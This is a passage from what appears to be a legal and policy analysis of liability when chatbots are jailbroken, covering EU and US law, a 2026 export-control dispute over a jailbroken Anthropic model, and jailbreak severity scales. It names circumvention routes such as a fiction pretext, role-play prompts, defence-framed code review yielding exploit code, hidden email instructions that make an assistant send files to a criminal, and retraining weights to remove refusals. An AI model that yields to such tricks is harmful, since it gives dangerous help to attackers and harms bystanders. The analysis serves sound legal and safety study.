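The limits on damage are a bigger obstacle for the neighbour in the theft case. Article 6 covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data. A recital excludes "pure economic loss", which probably describes an emptied savings account, so the neighbour would need some other claim under national law to recover his savings. If the thief had also deleted the neighbour's family photos, he could claim the cost of restoring them under Article 6.

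### A bystander's claim

Suppose instead that the man jailbreaks the chatbot to get help building a bomb. The bomb goes off in his garage and injures him and his neighbour. The Directive covers this kind of damage to the neighbour, so he has to prove that the chatbot was defective and that the defect caused his injury.

Under Article 7 of the European Union's Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than the public at large is entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including reasonably foreseeable use and any cybersecurity requirements relevant to safety. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes, which leaves little room for a defence that the prompt was out of distribution. Warnings also cannot make an otherwise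 defective product safe.

The developer has two good replies. First, a product is not defective solely because a better one exists, so FAR.AI's comparison of four models would be useful evidence but not enough alone. Second, the recitals extend foreseeable use only to misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator's loss of concentration or the predictable behaviour of children. Building a bomb is not in that category, so the neighbour would have to argue that the public expects safeguards to resist unreasonable people in particular, because reasonable people seldom test them.

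If a product's very purpose is to prevent damage, as with a smoke alarm, Article 7 also requires courts to take into account any failure to fulfil that purpose. A chatbot has other purposes, but the rule could apply to a classifier that a company sells to protect other companies' chatbots.

Article 10 lets a court presume a defect in some cases. The case closest to a jailbreak is an "obvious malfunction" during reasonably foreseeable use or under ordinary circumstances, such as a bottle that explodes when someone picks it up. For this presumption, a recital limits reasonably foreseeable use to the intended use, ordinary uses, and uses that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". Jailbreaking is readily predictable, but making a bomb is unlawful, so the neighbour could argue instead that the circumstances were ordinary, because chatbots receive jailbreaks every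 day. He would still have to show that the malfunction was obvious, and many people would see only a chatbot answering its user.

The claimant has a better chance under the rule for complex cases. If proving the defect is still excessively difficult for technical reasons after the developer has disclosed its evidence, the claimant needs to show only that a defect is likely and does not have to explain how the model works. A recital gives machine learning as an example of the complexity courts should consider.

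The rules on evidence may help him even more. Once his claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, including new documents compiled from its records. The court could ask how many safety-training examples resembled his prompt and how often users send similar prompts. It could also ask for the test records that Article 55 of the AI Act requires. If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective.

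### The development-risk defence

Article 11 exempts a manufacturer from liability if it proves that no one could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The test uses the most advanced knowledge accessible, so not reading its own reports doesn't help a developer qualify for the exemption.

For a hosted chatbot, the relevant period can be long, because a manufacturer keeps control of a product for as long as it can supply updates. Article 11 refers to knowledge at release "or" during the period of control, and a developer would presumably rely on the release date. The main recital on the defence mentions only the period of control. If courts follow the recital, a jailbreak published the day before the explosion could defeat the defence.

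The developer's argument is weak even if the jailbreak is new. If the defect is the model's general vulnerability to jailbreaks, researchers have known about it for years. If the defect is this particular vulnerability, the man discovered it himself, so it is hard to argue that nobody could have. The defence suits a drug whose side effects no existing test could detect better than it suits a chatbot that an amateur jailbroke. Member states may also remove the defence for specific types of product when the public interest justifies it.

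The Directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who shares a model's weights is exempt, but a company that releases weights as part of its business may not be. Under a recital, however, manufacturers are not liable for missing security updates when they cannot control whether the updates are installed, as is the case with downloaded weights.

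### Is a jailbreak a cybersecurity vulnerability?

Suppose the neighbour has proved a defect that contributed to his injury. In an American court, the developer might still argue that the man's crime was a superseding cause. Article 13 rules out the equivalent argument by providing that a third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. If the neighbour's losses are €200,000 and the man is mostly to blame, the developer still owes the neighbour the full amount, though it can try to recover some of it from the man under national law.

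The recital on this rule gives the example of a third party who exploits a product's cybersecurity vulnerability. The Directive does not define a vulnerability, but the EU's Cyber Resilience Act defines one as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, a definition broad enough to include many jailbreaks. The AI Act also treats inputs designed to cause a model to make a mistake as a cybersecurity problem.

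On the other hand, a security flaw usually lets an attacker read someone else's data or take control of their machine. The man used his own account and received only text. A developer could also point out that several large competitors do not accept jailbreaks in their programmes for reporting security flaws.

A jailbreak can probably count as a vulnerability under the Directive, at least when it defeats a safeguard meant to protect other people. The neighbour does not need to show this for Article 13, which covers any act by a third party, because the recital gives only an example. The classification matters more earlier, when the neighbour must prove a defect. If jailbreaks are vulnerabilities, a developer that fails to meet mandatory cybersecurity requirements may face a presumption that its model is defective. The recital also concerns a vulnerability that makes the product less safe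 than the public may expect. A court could accept that a jailbreak exploits a vulnerability and still find that no chatbot could reasonably have resisted it.

### The claim of the person who wrote the prompt

The man's own claim starts in the same way as his neighbour's. He is a natural person with a physical injury, and the test of defect does not depend on what he in particular was entitled to expect. If the chatbot was defective when his neighbour was hurt, it was presumably defective when he was. The terms of use do not bar his claim, because Article 15 of the Directive prevents manufacturers from limiting their liability to injured people by contract.

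A person injured while building a bomb will probably lose his claim because the second half of Article 13 lets a court reduce or refuse compensation when the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage. If his losses are €100,000 and the court blames him for 95% of them, he gets €5,000. The court could also award him nothing, which seems more likely given what he was doing.

The result could be quite different for a 13-year-old who copies a role-play prompt from social media, gets instructions for a dangerous stunt and breaks her back. Under the recitals, manufacturers should allow for the foreseeable behaviour of children, and a court would probably assign her much less fault. A European family in the Raines' position could make the same argument about a distressed teenager who told a chatbot that he was writing a story. But if a child's jailbreak leads to a parent's injury, the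 court may reduce the parent's compensation because of the child's fault, since the parent is responsible for the child.

### The ban on "nudification"

The Digital Omnibus also amended the AI Act to ban AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). On the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how such apps reach people through their services.

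An app made for this purpose is illegal. A general image model is a harder case if its developer forbids such pictures but users find a way to make them. Placing that model on the market is also illegal if the result is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

"Reproducible" appears to exclude a one-off result, but a jailbreak that thousands of people can copy would qualify. The words about technical modification distinguish typing a prompt from retraining a downloaded model. The safeguards must account for foreseeable misuse, and a recital in the European Union's amendment expressly includes "reasonably foreseeable circumvention of the preventive measures". The recital lists refusal training, filters and abuse detection among the possible measures. The provider must also correct misuse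 that it observes or others report.

A provider can therefore comply even if someone jailbreaks its system, as long as its safeguards match the state of the art, demonstrably work well enough and are improved when someone reports a way around them. Unlike the Product Liability Directive, this part of the ban depends on what the provider did, so it is closer to negligence. A company that ignored a researcher's report would have difficulty defending itself under either law.

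It is unclear how well the safeguards must work. The article requires them to "reliably prevent" the forbidden images, while the recital accepts measures that "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. If users make 10 million attempts a month, a safeguard that fails once in 10,000 attempts would let through 1,000 images a month. A regulator might accept that failure rate if no competitor does better, or might consider the number of victims too high. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until January 8, 2027, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

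The ban also applies to a "deployer" who uses an app for this purpose. Stanciuc writes that it covers anyone who does so, but the AI Act's definition of "deployer" excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities. A business that gets around a model's safeguards to make these images breaks the ban, but a man who does it at home with a colleague's photograph probably does not. He may still be committing a crime under national law.

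The ban could also have prevented people from testing safeguards against child abuse material, because a test that gets past them produces such material. A recital therefore allows adversarial testing where national law recognises a defence for it.

National market surveillance authorities are the primary enforcers, according to Kitson (2026) in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*. But the Commission's AI Office will be the enforcer for many leading chatbots, because the amended Act gives it sole authority, with some exceptions, over systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group.

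The ban itself does not entitle a woman to damages if someone "nudifies" her picture. The Product Liability Directive does not compensate a violation of privacy alone, so to claim under it she would need a medically recognised psychological injury. If she has one, the provider's breach of the ban could help her, because a court that regards the ban as a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent such injuries would have to presume that the system was defective.

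### Texas and the misuse of AI by others

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, depends much more on intent. Among other things, it forbids developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. A developer that trains its model to refuse requests for help with such acts has the opposite aim, so it would be unlikely to break this rule even if its safeguards were careless.

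The Act also gives developers an express defence when another person uses their system in a prohibited way. Under European law, the relevant questions would be whether the developer should have foreseen the jailbreak and what it did to prevent it. In Texas, another person's misuse of the system may be enough to end the state's case against the developer.

A second defence protects defendants that discover a violation through their own testing, including adversarial testing. This gives companies a reason to look for weaknesses. The state's attorney general must also give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing.

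These defences apply to penalties under the Act, which only the attorney general can enforce. Injured people cannot sue under the Act, but the defences are not a general immunity, so the victim of a jailbreak in Texas could still bring an ordinary negligence or product liability claim.

### Proposals in Congress

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, and it is still a proposal. It would classify AI systems as products, which would remove OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is not one. It would also create a federal product liability claim, allowing plaintiffs to sue developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings, among other grounds.

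The bill treats misuse partly as a reason to hold deployers liable as well as developers. A deployer, such as a business that builds a service on another company's model, could be liable if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it against its intended purpose. Some victims could then sue a second company, but the deployer's liability would not by itself excuse a developer whose safeguards were badly designed.

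The senators who called for liability in autumn 2026 would go further and impose criminal as well as civil liability on both makers and users, according to Law360. This too is a proposal, and it creates no liability unless Congress enacts it.

Criminal liability for users would often overlap with existing law, since breaking into computers is already a federal crime. For makers, much would depend on what a prosecutor had to prove about their state of mind. If a maker were guilty whenever somebody misused its model, releasing one would be a serious legal risk, because OpenAI itself expects every such model to have some universal jailbreak. If the maker had to know about a specific weakness and ignore it, prosecutors could charge a company that read a researcher's warning and did nothing, but companies would also have another reason not to read such warnings.

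## Why did a jailbreak lead to the withdrawal of two Anthropic models in 2026?

Congress had passed none of these proposals by June 2026, when a reported jailbreak alarmed the US government. The Commerce Department instead used export controls, which normally keep sensitive goods such as advanced chips away from foreign rivals. It had never before enforced them to control access to an AI model, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The department acted against the model rather than anyone who had used it. Amazon researchers had written the prompts, and Anthropic knew of no harm that the prompts had caused.

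### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing, a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and nearly all human experts. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept those abilities from the public, so a jailbreak could have serious consequences.

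Amazon's researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about the finding, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by SiliconANGLE.

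The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote that the government asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that Amodei refused. Tom's Hardware quotes Sacks as saying that the administration then acted "reluctantly". Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

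That letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached the company at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, even those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. On June 26, Commerce let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

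### Was it a jailbreak?

Most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing down the finding. The government published neither the order nor its reasons, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The government's account comes mainly from Sacks, who claimed that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Amazon has said even less. According to Ma (2026), in *'It's not a jailbreak'*, a spokesperson said that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it does not share the details.

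On the day of the order, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the technique as little more than asking the model to review some code and fix its flaws. The company said the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It later reported that in its tests, three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, identified the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit.

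These tests are the best evidence that the technique gave attackers nothing new. Amazon or the government could easily repeat them, so Anthropic would have taken a risk by misreporting them. But they cover only what Amazon's researchers got from the model. According to press reports summarised in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the worry was that the method gave access to the model's unrestricted abilities, such as finding unknown flaws. Both accounts could be true if the demonstration found only known flaws and officials feared that the same method would find unknown ones. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos.

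Anthropic also changed its account, mentioning only the identification of vulnerabilities in its first statement and adding the exploit code on June 30. The company says the whole finding was a borderline case involving routine defensive work. That is convincing for the list of flaws but less so for the exploit, because Anthropic's own rules for Fable 5 include exploit development among the high-risk activities that its classifiers should block. By those rules a safeguard partly failed, even if the resulting code was of little use to anyone.

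Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, went further than Anthropic. After reading the Amazon paper, which Anthropic had shown her, she wrote, "It's not a jailbreak." She called the technique "Defense Oriented Prompting" and said it drew on abilities that defenders need.

Whether Moussouris is right depends partly on the definition of a jailbreak. Wei and colleagues' definition tends to support her, because someone who asks a model to repair code has not disguised a forbidden request, and Anthropic wants Fable 5 to repair code. Anthropic's broader definition includes prompts that only get past a classifier, so the company calls the finding a "minor" jailbreak, its least serious class. The government seems to have judged the technique by what it might lead to rather than by what it is useful for, as Moussouris did.

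The jailbreak may not have been the government's only reason. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a separate fear about Chinese access to Mythos. The administration had also been feuding with Anthropic since at least February, when it designated the company a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and some observers suspected the government was singling the company out. Without the government's own account of its reasons, outsiders can't tell how much each of these mattered.

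### What a wider safety margin costs

Because attackers and defenders do much of the same work, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups.

| Group | Example | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a network to test its defences | Block, until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
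| Benign | Debugging, or fixing a known flaw | Allow, apart from some mistaken blocks |

Whether work in the second group is criminal or legitimate depends on who is doing it and with whose permission, and the text of a request seldom proves either. Anthropic therefore blocks that entire group and adds the safety margin, which covers much of the third group and a little of the fourth. Because of the margin, a prompt that only just gets past the classifier is usually harmless.

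Some invented figures illustrate the tradeoff. Suppose that 100 of every million requests are harmful. With a narrow margin, the classifier misses ten of these and wrongly blocks 10,000 harmless requests. With a wider margin, it misses only four but blocks 30,000 harmless requests. The wider margin stops six more harmful requests but blocks 20,000 more harmless ones, or over 3,000 for each additional harmful request stopped.

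Many users had already complained about Fable 5's wide margin. The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

A blocked request goes to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, so the user usually still gets some help. However, Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, so an attacker whom the new classifier stops may get much the same answer from it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the fix did little to reduce the danger from this finding, and most of the burden fell on honest programmers. The fix would be more useful if the same technique could also have reached Fable 5's rarer abilities.

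Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own experts thought highly of the safeguards in place when it issued the order.

As part of its monitoring, Anthropic requires Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks. It acknowledges that this policy harms its relations with them.

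### A scale for severity

The trouble in June arose partly because nobody had agreed how severe a jailbreak must be before a government intervenes. Mitchell's *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (2026) reports that in early July Anthropic published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it was developing with its Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Four criteria determine a jailbreak's level, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

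| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The jailbreak significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes specialist knowledge | The technique is already public |

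The assessor adds up the four scores to get a provisional level. They may then raise it, for example because no quick fix exists, but they may not lower it. If the score for capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to discover the flaw when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak severe. A jailbreak that got a model to do the same thing today would be CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

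On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would also be CJS-0. The other three criteria would not count, although a technique so close to an ordinary request would presumably score high for ease and discoverability. But if the government could show that the technique found even a few flaws that other models miss, those scores would count and the level could rise sharply. The scale would have narrowed the June dispute to whether other models could find the same flaws, which testers can check, but it would not have settled the dispute by itself.

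Measuring jailbreaks against existing tools makes sense for deciding what to fix first. A developer could make a similar argument about causation in a lawsuit, saying that the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. But a court would need the score for the day of the attack. A company that lost data through Log4Shell in 2021 suffered the same loss even though scanners could later detect the flaw. If one developer's poor safeguards make a dangerous ability widely available, that can also lower the scores for jailbreaks of other developers' models.

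The developer would often score its own product. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers dispute the severity of reports and decide alone how quickly to update their safeguards. A public scale gives the person who reported the jailbreak a basis for argument, but it does not oblige the developer to act.

According to Ferreira, the rating that the Frontier Model Forum proposed in November 2026 follows the style of CVSS, the system security teams use to score software flaws. Its criteria closely match the first three of Anthropic's, but it has no separate criterion for discoverability. The Forum represents several competing companies, whereas Anthropic wrote its draft just after the government had forced it to withdraw two models.

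Comparing jailbreaks to software flaws may create legal problems for the companies. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that jailbreaking is best understood as the AI equivalent of exploiting a vulnerability. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists jailbreaks as examples of "vulnerabilities, weaknesses, and exploitable flaws", which may compromise a model's "intended functionality". This wording would help an injured person's lawyer argue that the product was defective. The Forum was describing what its members share with one another, not conceding that their products are legally defective, but a jury might give that distinction little weight.

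### Why the order was not a finding of defect

The export-control order would be weak evidence for a plaintiff claiming that Fable 5 was defective. Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows Commerce to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Neither requires Commerce to find that a safer design was feasible, that the product's risks outweighed its benefits, or that anyone was hurt. Commerce can also impose the licence requirement by letter, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new regulation.

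The order's terms make much more sense if the government was worried about who could reach a powerful tool than if it was judging a safeguard to be faulty. The order left Americans free, in principle, to go on using both models, though a faulty safeguard would be dangerous whatever the user's nationality. It also covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic had deliberately released with fewer safeguards. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. The following month, Fable 5 did much better in FAR.AI's tests than two rival models.

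It isn't clear that the order was lawful. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that using software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued the government to overturn the order.

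Anthropic objected that if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall, new releases would essentially stop across the industry. That is a good argument against recalling models over any jailbreak, since testers find jailbreaks in practically everything. But Sacks described a different rule, under which the government acts when a jailbreak is grave and the developer refuses to fix it. This is closer to how a court would think about negligence. Anthropic's objection doesn't answer it, and the company's better answer is that this jailbreak was not grave.

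In a lawsuit, the events behind the order could therefore matter more than the order itself. Sacks's account implies that Anthropic knew of a serious weakness and kept selling the model, while Anthropic's account is that it examined a report, found that weaker models could do the same, and reasonably left the model online. Anthropic's internal records of that assessment would be the most useful evidence. The new classifier shows that a fix was possible within about two weeks. Federal courts generally do not let a plaintiff use a later fix to prove a defect, but they may admit it as evidence if the company denies that a fix was feasible.

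Developers may also conclude that it is safer to tell the government less. According to Ma, Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that companies might become less willing to discuss vulnerabilities with officials, or might keep more models in-house. That would add to the fear of liability that Barton-Cooper and Gleave already suspect developers have.

Anthropic's predictions would probably come up in any future case. The company has said that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, that it expects many minor jailbreaks and some narrow harmful ones, and that someone will probably find a universal one eventually. Like a similar admission by OpenAI, these statements make it hard for the developer to claim that a jailbreak was a surprise, but easier to argue that one jailbreak does not prove a defect.

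Anthropic also said that two things would make up for the imperfection: jailbreaks would either be narrow or take substantial resources to produce, and monitoring would catch the successful ones quickly. A plaintiff could hold the company to those claims. If a teenager found a universal jailbreak in an afternoon and used it for a month, the warning that jailbreaks are inevitable would not explain why this one took so little to produce or why nobody noticed it.

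## How can misuse be told apart from malfunction?

In the dispute over Fable 5, Amazon's researchers meant no harm, and Anthropic and the government disagreed about how badly the safeguards had failed, so neither "misuse" nor "malfunction" obviously fit. Three prominent taxonomies of AI failures also classify jailbreaks differently.

### Where three taxonomies put jailbreaks

In *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019), Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues from Microsoft and Harvard sort failures by whether anyone caused them on purpose. They list 11 intentional failures, in which an adversary tries to subvert the system, and six unintentional ones. The list predates chatbot jailbreaks, which would fit among the intentional failures. The nearest entry is "reprogramming", in which a specially written query gets a system to do a task its creator never intended.

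The taxonomy lists "distributional shift" as an unintentional failure. Its example is a pair of software agents that learned to avoid lava in a simulated world, then failed to avoid it when researchers moved it slightly. Because the taxonomy sorts failures by cause, a jailbreak would count as intentional however unusual its wording.

Siva Kumar and colleagues also ask whether each attacker is "technologically" misusing the system. They answer no for attacks that work through ordinary queries, because the attacker queries the system as any customer would and needs no special privileges. By that standard, a jailbreak is an intentional failure but not misuse. This meaning of "misuse" is much narrower than the one in tort law. It concerns unauthorised access, but a customer with authorised access can still use a product in a way its maker forbids.

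*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by NIST, sorts attacks by the attacker's aim: making a system unavailable to other people, making it perform badly, or extracting private information. For models that generate text or images, it adds a fourth aim, "misuse enablement", or deliberately getting around the owner's restrictions on how the system is used. This category includes jailbreaks and retraining a model to remove its refusals. Prompt injections through hidden text mostly fall under the other three aims. The taxonomy doesn't cover failures that happen without an attacker, so it doesn't distinguish misuse from malfunction.

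"Enablement" is a useful word because it separates getting past a safeguard from whatever the person does next. A tester paid by a developer to find jailbreaks routinely gets past safeguards but never goes on to misuse the model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which come from widespread use of AI across society. It defines malicious use as using something to cause harm intentionally. It has no section on jailbreaks under these headings and discusses them mainly in a later chapter, as a weakness of technical safeguards. Prompt injection appears in the part on malfunctions, in a box about failures that attackers cause deliberately. The same part lists out-of-distribution failures as a reliability problem, so a developer who argues that a jailbreak prompt was out of distribution is describing a malfunction in the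 report's terms.

None of the three documents is meant to settle who should pay for an injury, although Siva Kumar and colleagues wrote theirs partly for lawyers. NIST states that its document sets no legal standard.

### Six possible tests

A court, an insurer or a regulator may still have to decide whether to call a particular event misuse or malfunction. They can do this in at least six ways, and each works badly in some cases.

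The user's intent is the most natural test, but it takes no account of the product. Someone who sets out to hurt people deserves blame, yet by this test a chatbot that gave bomb instructions to anyone who asked would never malfunction as long as only would-be bombers asked. Intent is also hard to infer from a transcript, because a researcher who probes a model for harmful answers may type the same words as a criminal. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that such a researcher also violates the developer's usage policies.

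Another test compares what the model did with what the developer's specification required. It is easy to apply because the evidence is usually in writing. It works worst for attacks by experts. If a team works for months to get a forbidden answer, the answer still breaks the rules, so it counts as a malfunction even if no developer could have prevented it. A developer that published no rules could not fail the test, which is a version of Geistfeld's "perfection tax".

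The novelty of an input matters because it seems unfair to blame a company for failing to prepare for something nobody had seen. An engineer treats failure on an unfamiliar input as an ordinary malfunction, but a defendant offers the unfamiliarity as an excuse. Even if a court accepts that excuse, a test based on novelty gives the wrong result when someone has retrained a downloaded model. The attacker has changed the model instead of the prompt, so the model now answers familiar requests.

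A court could also ask how much effort and skill the user needed. This separates a safeguard that fails within minutes from one that works for months, and developers already score ease of use in their severity scales. But it is hard to decide whose effort counts, because one person may spend weeks finding a jailbreak that thousands of others then paste in seconds. Time alone is also misleading, since a lonely user may type for hundreds of hours without ever trying to bypass a safeguard. Skill can also spread quickly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a report that Boko Haram, a terrorist group, trains its members in jailbreaking to help them troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks.

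Who is harmed matters because a person who defeats a safeguard and suffers from the answer took a risk that a stranger did not. This is persuasive for an adult who jailbreaks a chatbot out of bravado. It is cruel when applied to someone in distress, who wrote every message but never knowingly accepted a risk. It can also make the label depend on luck. If a man builds a bomb from a chatbot's answer and it injures only him, the event counts as misuse under this test, but if a fragment hits his neighbour, the same answer counts as a malfunction.

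Finally, a court could look for the party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply, which lawyers call the "cheapest cost avoider". Making that party pay gives it a reason to take the precaution. Taken literally, the test would always make the criminal liable, because not stealing costs nothing. The court therefore has to exclude people whom the prospect of paying won't deter, and compare the rest. That comparison can be very hard after an expert attack, when the developer, the victim's bank and the victim could each have taken precautions, but nobody knows what those would have cost.

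### Six cases

The following cases are invented. In each one, the developer's rules forbade what the model did.

- A woman in distress talks to a chatbot for weeks without trying to get around anything. It eventually gives her dangerous advice, and she hurts herself.
- A man asks for dangerous information. The chatbot refuses but adds that it could discuss the subject for a story, much as the Raines allege ChatGPT did with their son. The man says he is writing a story, gets the information and hurts himself.
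- A thief copies a jailbreak that has been on a public forum for a month, and uses the answer to rob a stranger.
- A team of expert criminals spends three months finding a new jailbreak, then robs a stranger.
- An office worker asks an AI assistant to summarise her email. One message contains hidden instructions of a well-known kind, and the assistant sends her files to a criminal.
- A man downloads a model's weights, retrains the model until it stops refusing, and uses it to rob a stranger.

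The table shows which label each test favours. The novelty column uses the defendant's version, in which an unfamiliar input counts towards misuse.

| Case | Intent | Specification | Novelty | Effort | Victim | Cheapest prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed user | Malfunction | Malfunction | Malfunction | Malfunction | Misuse | Malfunction |
| Suggested story | Unclear | Malfunction | Malfunction | Malfunction | Misuse | Malfunction |
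| Copied jailbreak | Misuse | Malfunction | Malfunction | Malfunction | Malfunction | Malfunction |
| Expert attack | Misuse | Malfunction | Misuse | Misuse | Malfunction | Unclear |
| Prompt injection | Malfunction | Malfunction | Malfunction | Malfunction | Malfunction | Malfunction |
| Stripped model | Misuse | Malfunction | Malfunction | Unclear | Malfunction | Unclear |

### Where the tests disagree

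The prompt injection is the only case where every test gives the same result. The office worker did nothing wrong, the trick was familiar, and somebody else wrote the instruction that hurt her. But the tests agree only if she is treated as the user. The man who sent the email was certainly misusing something, so calling a case "misuse" always requires specifying who did the misusing.

The man who said he was writing a story is harder to classify. He gave a false reason, which is mildly deceptive, but the chatbot had suggested it. If he had read about the trick online and tried it unprompted, the intent column would lean towards misuse, while the specification, novelty and effort columns would not change. It therefore matters who first suggested the story, which a transcript usually shows.

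In the copied jailbreak and the expert attack, the criminals have the same intent, the victims are equally innocent, and the model breaks the same rules. Many people will still feel that the developer owes something to the victim of the copied jailbreak and perhaps nothing to the victim of the expert attack. That view must rest on novelty, effort or the cost of prevention, because the two cases don't differ on anything else in the table.

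It is unclear how hard the expert attack would have been to prevent, because the team's attempts left three months of evidence in the developer's logs. Ordinary monitoring might have caught the team easily if they used a handful of accounts, but perhaps not if they spread their attempts over a thousand.

The developer's safeguards on the stripped model did not fail in use, because the thief had removed them, even though the specification, novelty and the victim's identity all point to a malfunction. The better question is whether the developer could have done something before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes filtering harmful material out of the training data as a promising way to make downloadable models resist tampering. Filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours, and it is expensive and makes mistakes. A developer could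 probably leave out much of what a model would need to help with biological weapons, but would have far more trouble leaving out what a thief needs to break into accounts, because that overlaps with ordinary programming.

The columns shouldn't be added up, because novelty and effort overlap heavily. A jailbreak that takes months to find is usually new, so counting both counts the same fact twice. The cost of prevention seems the best guide to what the developer owes, and the effort a jailbreak takes seems the most practical evidence of that cost. If a public technique defeats a safeguard in 15 minutes, the developer could probably have improved it cheaply. Intent is a much better guide to what should happen to the user.

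### Should the labels exclude each other?

There are practical reasons to require a single label. An incident database that files a jailbreak under both headings may count it twice. If an insurance policy covers product failures but excludes deliberate misuse, the insurer has to know which one happened. California's misuse defence works somewhat like an exclusive label, because it succeeds only if the misuse was the sole cause of the harm.

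Treating misuse and malfunction as mutually exclusive would also keep the word "malfunction" useful. Testers have found jailbreaks in practically every model, so if each successful jailbreak counted as a malfunction, the word would no longer help a buyer or a judge tell a good chatbot from a bad one.

A jailbreak can be both misuse and malfunction, so the developer should close the attacker's account and repair the weakness. Similarly, if a drunk driver hits a motorway barrier and the barrier collapses, the police charge the driver and engineers inspect the barrier, and neither group has to wait for the other. A developer who records the jailbreak only as misuse may close the account but leave the weakness unrepaired.

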